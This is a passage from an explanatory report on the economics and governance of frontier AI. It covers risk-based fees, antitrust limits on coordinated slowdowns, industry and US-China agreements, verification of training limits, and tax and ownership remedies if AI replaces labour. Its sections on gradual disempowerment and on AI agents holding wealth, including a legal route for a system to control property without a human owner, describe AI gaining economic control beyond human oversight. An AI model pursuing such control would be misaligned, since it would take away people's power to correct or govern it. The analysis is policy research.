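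The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including some who work for the developers. It would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. But experts who work for a developer might care more about lowering its fee than about earning the reward. If an answer could lower a $100 billion fee by 1%, the developer would save $1 billion.

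Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects supported by several developers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If three developers each give $1 million, the project receives $9 million, of which $6 million is public money. If one developer gives $3 million, the project receives no public money. The formula rewards research that many companies find useful but that each would otherwise leave to the others.

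The fee would be only as accurate as the risk estimate used to set it. In the worked example, the company goes ahead if the fee is below $20 billion, so its decision depends on whether the experts put the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe above or below 0.2%. No developer, insurer or government can currently measure such a risk that precisely.

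## Can competitors agree to slow down, and would the agreement hold?

Rival AI developers could probably agree to slow down if a government took part, but the agreement would last only if someone could catch and punish cheating. A private agreement between them to delay new models would risk breaking American competition law. By early December 2026, the leading American developers had publicly agreed to audits of their safety controls but not to any limit on how fast they develop AI.

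### When do rivals restrain themselves?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. In a large group, each member gets only a tiny share of the benefit from its own effort, so it leaves the work to others. Small groups do better because each member's share is larger. Olson also argued that rivals in a market usually need every competitor to join an agreement to limit sales, because an outsider would take the sales that the others gave up. The last company to join can therefore demand a lot in return for joining.

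The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied why some communities had shared pastures or irrigation water for centuries while others had ruined theirs. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where no family could send more cows to the summer pasture than it could feed through the winter. The official who caught a cheat kept half of the fine. On some Spanish canals, the farmer next in line for water watched the farmer whose turn was ending. In the groups that lasted, members knew who belonged, could watch one another easily, and punished a first offence lightly and later ones more heavily. They expected to deal with one another for years, and governments let them set their own rules.

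Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions:

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| A small group | Yes within the United States, but Chinese developers are outside it |
| Repeated dealings | Yes, unless one developer expects a decisive lead |
| Visible conduct | Rivals can see released models, but not most training |
| Graduated penalties | No |
| Freedom to make their own rules | Doubtful under competition law |

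Repeated dealings help less when rivals are slow to notice cheating, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose that two developers repeat the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with a chance *q* of another round after each one. Each goes slowly until it notices the other racing, after which both race for good. If both go slowly throughout, each gets an expected total of 3/(1 − *q*) points. A developer that races gets 4 points a round for the *k* rounds before its rival reacts and 2 a round after that, for an expected total of (4 − 2*q*^*k*)/(1 − *q*). Going slowly is at least as good if *q*^*k* is at least one half.

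If *q* is 0.9, the promise holds with a delay of at most six rounds before the rival reacts. If *q* is 0.7, because each developer thinks the next model may well decide the race, the promise holds with a delay of at most one round.

### Can rivals legally agree to delay a product?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output. They judge most other cooperation between rivals by the "rule of reason", comparing its benefits for competition with its harms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* argues that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output, and that the choice of test would decide the case. A company that violates the act can be fined $100 million, and its managers can go to prison for up to ten years.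 Customers who sue and win receive three times their losses.

An agreement to slow down AI development may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the legal test is whether an agreement harms competition, not whether competition is good for the public. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent officials from weighing AI safety against lost competition.

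Courts and officials have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the American government accused the four largest domestic car makers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls. The companies settled and promised not to do it.

European law is equally strict about cartels but has a wider exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though none of the three had fixed a price. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

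The exception covers agreements that bring enough progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave some competition. In 1999 the Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because customers would save on electricity and pollution would fall. AI developers could make a similar case for withholding one dangerous kind of model. A halt to all training would be harder to justify because it would remove much more of the competition between them.

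### Safety standards, joint research and exemptions

Both legal systems are much more lenient toward shared safety standards. European guidelines treat a standard as low-risk if any company can help write it, the process is open, nobody has to adopt it and everyone can access it on fair terms. American courts normally judge such standards under the rule of reason. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise concerns. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, published on Mondaq, suggests that AI developers could rely on similar reasoning to share reports of accidents and model weaknesses. Talks about release dates or spending on training would be much riskier. The law is therefore most permissive about the kind of cooperation that does not slow the race in Gan's model.

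The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some extra protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If its members notify the government within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, not three times as much. The act would cover a shared laboratory that tested whether models obey their operators. But it does not protect most promises to restrict members' own research or sales, so a joint promise to stop training would still be exposed to ordinary antitrust liability.

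AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption in a July 2026 bill, which would cover only the sharing of information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

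Officials have been sceptical of a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Most of the experts in the Chamber's survey also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned agreement. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own panel and published no count, so the survey is only rough evidence of expert opinion.

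Guidance cannot stop private lawsuits, and one has already begun. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Several executives have publicly favoured slowing down, but their statements are weak evidence of an agreement because each company can legally slow down on its own.

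A government could remove most of the legal risk by ordering the slowdown. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and they may lobby for that law together even if it would help them against smaller rivals. Without an order, the Defense Production Act of 1950 might also protect them. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. But officials normally use the Act to increase production, so a court might not accept it as a defence for a slowdown.

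### What have the companies agreed to?

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei took up the phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. In the first of the three steps he proposed, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with much the same access as employees, as American bank supervisors do in large banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone.

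Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. In Holland & Knight's example, a developer whose model could break into software at a certain success rate would have to show that the model was safe before training it further. Developers could also limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that this step might need government mediation or a waiver of competition law. The third step would bring in undemocratic governments, with inspections to check that they complied.

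Altman and Musk supported the call on the same day. On September 21, OpenAI proposed international technical standards led by the United States. Supporting the idea committed these companies to little, since nobody had yet set a binding limit.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four requirements. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards, and accepted that these steps might later become law.

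Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it could also have some legal force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and falsely claiming to follow the accord might count as deception. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

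On December 3, administration officials and the companies set dates for some of this work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. By then, the companies will "aim to" have board committees review their compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

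Since the companies choose and pay their auditors, the audits may be too lenient. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less. The signatories could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

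### What have the United States and China agreed to?

American companies would find it easier to slow down if Chinese ones did too. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks on AI. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power network, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

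An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says the channel's value depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best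 option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the meeting.

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on AI training. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Still, the leaders had met three times in 2026 and planned to meet again in December. Regular meetings would make a future agreement easier to maintain, because each side would have more to lose by breaking it.

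### Pledges that take effect together

A company that would slow down if its rivals did may be afraid to go first. An assurance contract removes that fear because it binds the companies that sign only once enough of them have signed. The parties first write down what each must do, such as not training any model above a stated size for a year. They then set a deadline and the number of companies that must sign, such as all six leading developers. If too few have signed by the deadline, nobody is bound.

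Ordinary conditional promises are weaker. If Anthropic promised to slow down once OpenAI had, and OpenAI promised to slow down once Anthropic had, both could keep their promises while racing forever.

In the stag hunt from the first section, each developer gets 4 if both go slowly and 2 if both race. If either refuses to sign, the contract never takes effect and both race:

| | B signs | B refuses |
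|---|---|---|
| A signs | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| A refuses | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A can't lose by signing and may gain 2 points, so both developers have good reason to sign. They also have reason to comply, because a developer that broke the contract would get 3 points instead of 4.

In the prisoner's dilemma, signing is equally safe and raises each developer's payoff from 2 to 3 if both comply. But once the contract takes effect, a developer that secretly races while the other complies gets 4. Developers therefore have a reason to sign, but the contract doesn't enforce compliance.

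A penalty can fix this if breaches are likely to be detected. Racing gains a developer 1 point, so a developer does better by not racing if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 1. The penalty of 1.5 points suggested in the first section works only if the chance of detection is above two thirds. If that chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed 10 points, far more than anyone can win in the game.

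Developers who agree to slow down could deposit money with a third party, then lose a little of it for a first breach and more for later ones. But American courts generally won't enforce a contract that breaks competition law, so a private agreement needs government approval both to make its penalties enforceable and to protect its members from lawsuits.

An agreement among more than two companies also needs a signature threshold that is hard to change. Suppose there are six companies, and each one that slows down loses 5 points but makes the world safer, which is worth 2 points to every company, itself included. A company that slows down alone ends up 3 points worse off, but if all six slow down, each gains 7. If the contract requires all six signatures, a single refusal leaves everyone with nothing, so each company has reason to sign. But if one refuses and the others then settle for five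 signatures, those five gain 5 points each and the holdout gains 10. A company that expects the others to settle will therefore refuse.

### What would inspectors have to check?

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each developer has, what the chips are doing and what the resulting models can do. Large data centres are the easiest to find because they use as much electricity as a city and satellites can photograph them during construction. Smaller sites are harder to find, and smugglers have allegedly taken Nvidia's best chips to China.

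Seeing a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. From outside, training by reinforcement learning can look much like serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) described six ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues thought governments could eventually combine these methods, but many had yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

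Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could achieve eight times as much with the same chips. Inspectors would have to test the models as well and lower the limit from time to time.

At American companies, Amodei's embedded evaluators could probably check much of this sooner than any new chip could. They could report only whether a developer had stayed within the limit, which would keep its plans secret from rivals and reduce the risk under competition law. A foreign government is much less likely to admit such evaluators to its most important laboratories.

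### The ozone treaty and the germ-weapons treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have phased out nearly all production of the chemicals it covers. Like an assurance contract, it could take effect only after enough parties had committed, in this case at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption. Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made it expensive not to join.

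Cheating on the CFC ban leaves traces in the air. Even with good instruments, though, scientists took until 2018 to report that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

The protocol was also an unusually easy case. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, doing so would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion, so it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Chemical companies such as DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes.

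The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, partly inside an organisation that officially made medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

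AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so members of an agreement could refuse to supply outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol's members did. But a developer that gives up a more capable model has no substitute to sell, and a leading model may be worth a fortune. Dangerous AI research, like germ weapons research, can take place in ordinary commercial buildings next to harmless work. Large data centres are easier to find than biology laboratories, though, and employees could report cheating long before an accident exposed it.

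### The case against slowing down

Opponents point out that delay would also postpone AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 5% of those deaths, a four-year delay would lead to 12 million more deaths. Even if we count only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.15 percentage points. People who think that a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that waiting would teach developers little about safety, can reasonably doubt that a delay would lower the risk that much.

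Foreign competition is a harder problem. If American developers were nine months ahead of China's and stopped training for a year, they could lose their lead without making the world any safer. Restricting chip exports might lengthen the lead and give American companies more time to be careful, but it also gives China less reason to cooperate. The United States could offer to ease the restrictions in return for inspections, though this would help a rival that might later break the deal.

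Other critics think a slowdown would mainly protect the companies asking for it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The suspicion is reasonable because, even if AI were perfectly safe, established developers could profit from a joint slowdown by spending less on training and selling each model for longer. A regulator therefore can't assume that a company willing to slow down is concerned for the public.

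Rules that applied only to the largest training runs would spare most start-ups but would still restrict any newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders. Compliance could also be expensive. Anthropic's contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, which few start-ups could afford.

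## Would ownership, tax and income systems still work if AI replaced most labour?

If AI replaced most labour, rich countries could probably still raise enough money to support everyone, but ordinary people would have less power to demand that support. Most people own too little to live without a wage, and governments get much of their revenue from taxing wages. Public ownership of shares and different taxes could replace the lost income and revenue. Both would be easier to arrange while governments and employers still need workers.

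### Why governments and companies serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that states depend on their citizens for work, taxes and military service. A government has reason to build schools if it wants skilled workers, and to give soldiers rights if it wants them to serve willingly. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Companies need people as workers and customers. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it.

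History gives this idea some support. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) found that countries raised taxes on the rich mostly during wars that needed mass armies, and seldom just because more people had won the vote. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an older example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could be armed with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large parts of the population, and economic inequality fell after armies adopted it.

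### How people could lose influence without an AI rebellion

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This does not require any AI system to seize power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could take over most of the roles people fill because any institution that kept people in those roles would fall behind its competitors.

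Drago and Laine describe how this might happen in an office. A company finds that an AI system can do a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, so it stops hiring juniors. In the next recession it lays off the ones it has, and as the systems improve it replaces their managers too. A company that refused would lose business to cheaper rivals.

This is the least certain step, because it needs AI that is better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, including physical work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass layoffs might interrupt that progress by causing unrest or by reducing the consumer spending that ultimately pays for much of AI.

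If AI replaced most labour, people would lose most of their ways to push back against companies and governments. Strikes would not hurt a company that had no workers, and boycotts would matter less if consumers had little money. Elections could continue, but a government with automated police would have less to fear from protests if it ignored the results.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to pursue harmful goals more effectively where institutions already reward those goals. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public opinion, and a company with better AI could do the same faster. If a government tried to protect people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend for money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

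In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The severe outcome is much less likely, because governments would have to let it continue while their citizens went hungry.

### What oil states suggest

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the loss of the incentive to invest in people once AI produces most of the wealth. They compare it to the resource curse. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need educated taxpayers, and some countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to have poorer populations and worse governments.

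Oman and Equatorial Guinea were each ruled by a single autocrat for decades and had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which persuaded some rulers to share their wealth. AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat.

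Norway avoided the curse because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Haber and Menaldo doubt that there is a general curse. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over many decades and found that resource wealth did not usually make them less democratic.

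This evidence should reassure people in established democracies more than people elsewhere. It isn't conclusive, because AI might replace a country's soldiers and officials, which oil has never done.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A rapid rise in the share from company taxes would be an early sign that governments were becoming less dependent on workers.

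### When output doubles and wages fall

Suppose AI doubles a country's output from 100 to 200, but workers' share of it falls from 60% to 20%. The government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rent, at 15%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 12 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 24 |
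| Total revenue | 24 | 36 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 18% |

The government has 12 more to spend, although its share of the economy has shrunk. Workers' take-home pay has fallen by 14, from 42 to 28. If public services still cost 24, the government could use the extra revenue to replace most of what workers lost. Raising the tax on capital income from 15% to 16.25% would cover the rest, and the owners of capital would still have almost four times as much as before.

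The result depends heavily on growth. If output rose only to 120, revenue would fall to 21.6 and take-home pay to 16.8. To pay for the same services and make up the lost pay, the government would have to tax capital income at about 44%.

Tax revenue also depends on who receives the profits. If half of the capital income in the table went to foreign companies that the government could not tax, revenue would be 24, no more than before AI arrived. This could easily happen in countries that buy their AI from the United States or China.

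In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated six scenarios for an average rich country. Over ten years, tax revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15% lower. Once they included support for displaced workers, the government was up to 28% worse off. They present these results as illustrations of the risk, not forecasts.

### Would owning shares protect people?

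Capital income quadruples in the example, so someone with enough shares would not need a wage. But the richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the country's shares, and the poorer half own about 1%, according to Federal Reserve estimates. In 2022, nearly half of American families had no retirement account, and the typical family with one had about $87,000 in it. Withdrawing 4% of that a year would provide about $3,500. If AI made those savings ten times as valuable, the same 4% would provide about $35,000, enough to protect many middle-class families.

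AI's profits might not reach those savings. Ordinary savers mostly own shares in established companies, some of which AI could put out of business, and private investors could buy into Anthropic years before the public could.

A company can also dilute its shareholders. Suppose it has 100 shares worth $1 each and sells another 100 to insiders for 50 cents each. The company is then worth $150, each share is worth 75 cents, and the original owners' stake has lost a quarter of its value. Courts can stop an unfair sale like this, so shareholders' protection depends on working courts.

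Income from assets also depends on governments that respect property. In 1918 Russia's new communist government cancelled the tsarist state's bonds, which more than a million French people had bought. After the Second World War, shareholders in West German industry mostly kept their holdings, while those in the Soviet zone lost theirs. Owning assets in several countries offers some protection, but less if AI causes political upheaval in all of them.

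Even if people's savings were secure, society could become very rigid. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander discusses Laine's argument that AI advisers would earn everyone about the same return and nobody could catch up by working. At 20% a year for 20 years, $10,000 becomes $383,000 and $10 million becomes $383 million. The poorer saver is far better off, but the richer one still has a thousand times as much.

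### Can AI agents own things?

AI agents already trade and make payments, but in law the money belongs to somebody else. No major legal system treats an AI system as a person that can own property, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so. Banks must check their customers' identities, so an agent can't open an account in its own name, but it can use its owner's. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced services that let agents pay with a customer's card, within limits the customer sets. Under American law, an agent can also bind its owner to a contract that no person has read.

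Cryptocurrency is easier for an agent to control, because anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend the money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. Others sent it a new digital coin it had promoted, and its holdings rose above $1 million, though its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has suggested a way for an AI system to control property without a human owner. Someone would set up a limited liability company, write into its rules that it must follow the system's decisions, and resign as its last member. Other scholars doubt this would work, because most American states dissolve such a company soon after its last member leaves.

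If agents did accumulate wealth, their share could grow simply because they spent less than people. Suppose agents own 1% of all wealth and everyone earns 10% a year. People spend enough that their wealth grows by 4% a year, while agents reinvest everything. The agents would own half of all wealth after about 82 years. A yearly tax of about 5.5% on their wealth would keep their share at 1%, provided the government spent the money. Legislators would have plenty of time to respond, unless AI raised returns to several times 10%.

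People could lose control of companies much sooner, while still legally owning them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI make decisions about investments and suppliers because human review would slow them down. Shareholders would still receive dividends but might not understand the business well enough to know whether the amount was fair.

### Votes, cheaper goods and new jobs

People who lost their wages could still vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet public pensions are among the largest government expenses in most rich countries. Alexander thinks voters would quite likely tax huge fortunes once growth no longer depended on capitalists and the alternative was permanent rule by the rich.

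This is a good reason to expect redistribution in countries with fair elections and taxable AI companies. People elsewhere have less reason to expect it, since a Kenyan voter, for example, has no say over how the United States taxes Anthropic. Even in democracies, redistribution is uncertain, because Scheve and Stasavage found that the vote alone has seldom been enough to make governments tax the rich heavily.

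AI could also make goods cheaper. Suppose a worker's pay falls by a third. Half of the worker's spending goes on things that become 80% cheaper, such as software and legal advice, and half on housing and energy, which become 50% more expensive as data centres compete for land and power. The cost of living falls by 15%, which is less than the pay cut, so the worker can buy about 22% less than before. If AI produced enough, even a small amount of redistribution could make everyone comfortable. Drago and Laine accept this, but doubt that comfort would last for people who had no power to defend it.

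New work has replaced old work many times. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, yet most people still have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people free to do harder ones, whereas AI could learn the new tasks too. In a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and collapse before machines can do everything. In another version, some tasks stay hard to automate and wages eventually recover. Total wages could recover even if workers' share of output stayed small. If output in the example tripled instead of doubling, workers' 20% would again be worth 60.

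Evidence of AI's effect on employment is mixed. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. High interest rates and over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic could explain part of the gap. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark, but its data ended before agents could do long tasks. These results make a sudden collapse in employment look unlikely with current AI, but they provide little evidence about AI that could do most jobs.

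### Who would pay for the remedies?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend sharing ownership of AI before wages fall, because shares would gain the most value if AI succeeded. They would change taxes in stages as AI replaced more work. The main proposals differ in who pays and when:

| Remedy | Who pays | When it starts | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
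| Windfall clause | Shareholders of very successful developers | When profits pass a high threshold | The developer drops its promise, or competition keeps profits low |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers at first | When the government buys shares, with most income arriving later | Politicians spend the money on something else |
| Capital grants | Taxpayers or companies that give up shares | When recipients can use their grants | The grants are too small, or people sell them cheaply |
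| Shifted taxes | Consumers, then owners of AI | When legislators pass them | Profits move abroad, or other countries retaliate |

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A developer would promise to give away part of any profits that were large compared with world output. Suppose it promised 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output and 20% of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so a developer with annual profits below about $120 billion, as Anthropic's are now, would owe nothing. A developer that made $2 trillion in profit in a year would give away about $171 billion, or $21 for each person on Earth.

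OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, its investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any further profits would go to its nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced this cap with ordinary shares, including a 26% stake for the nonprofit.

Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all with the same cap. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion under the new arrangement. If it paid out $20 trillion, the nonprofit would get $19 trillion under the cap and $5.2 trillion under the new arrangement. The change helps the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and costs it most if AI takes over much of the economy. A developer could abandon a windfall clause in the same way unless the clause were a contract that outsiders could enforce.

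A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of a population. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil money, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway normally spends about 3% of it a year, roughly $9,000 per person. An American fund as large per person would have to hold over $100 trillion, more than all American listed companies were worth at the end of 2025. A new fund would therefore take decades to grow large enough to replace wages, unless AI shares rose enormously after it bought them.

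Politicians might also spend the money. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but since 2016 its politicians have used much of the money for other public spending. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the traditional formula would have paid. A very large fund could recreate the problem of the oil states, because the government would no longer need its citizens' taxes.

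Capital grants give investments directly to individuals, so a government can't cut them as easily as a yearly payment. Under a 2025 law, the United States gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028 and invests it in shares until the child is 18. At 7% a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by then, which could provide about $135 a year. Grants would have to be hundreds of times larger to replace a wage.

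Recipients might also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of buyers gained control of valuable businesses. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling their shares to raise money in an emergency.

Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxes from wages to consumption, because a tax on spending also reaches people who live on dividends. The tax can help the poor if it is combined with an equal payment to everyone. With a 20% tax and a $5,000 payment, someone who spends $10,000 pays $2,000 in tax and gains $3,000 overall, while someone who spends $1 million pays $200,000 in tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services sold to consumers but not those that businesses use, because taxing a factory's AI would discourage investment.

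A consumption tax would raise little if AI systems used most of the output themselves. In the example, a 20% tax would raise 24 if people consumed 120 of the 200, but only 4 if they consumed 20. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the systems' capital directly. In their simple model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4% a year. If the capital grew by 10% a year, a 4% tax would still leave it growing by about 6%. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

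Competition between countries could defeat any of these taxes. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI to support its people might fall behind one that did not. Smaller countries also have to consider how the United States would respond. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large technology companies' digital sales after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

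## What would more adaptive economic arrangements have to provide?

Better economic arrangements would have to do six things, and no existing or proposed design does all of them:

- Charge for shared risk. A developer should pay for the danger it adds for everybody, most of which it can now ignore.
- Keep stopping affordable. A developer that discovers a danger should be able to pause training without risking bankruptcy.
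- Bind all serious competitors. In Gan's model of racing, a developer that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.
- React as fast as AI changes. AI agents improve noticeably within months, while a new law often takes years.
- Fund safety work that benefits everyone. Rivals can copy published safety methods, so each developer has reason to leave the work to others.
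- Preserve public influence. People should keep some power over companies and governments even if nobody needs their labour.

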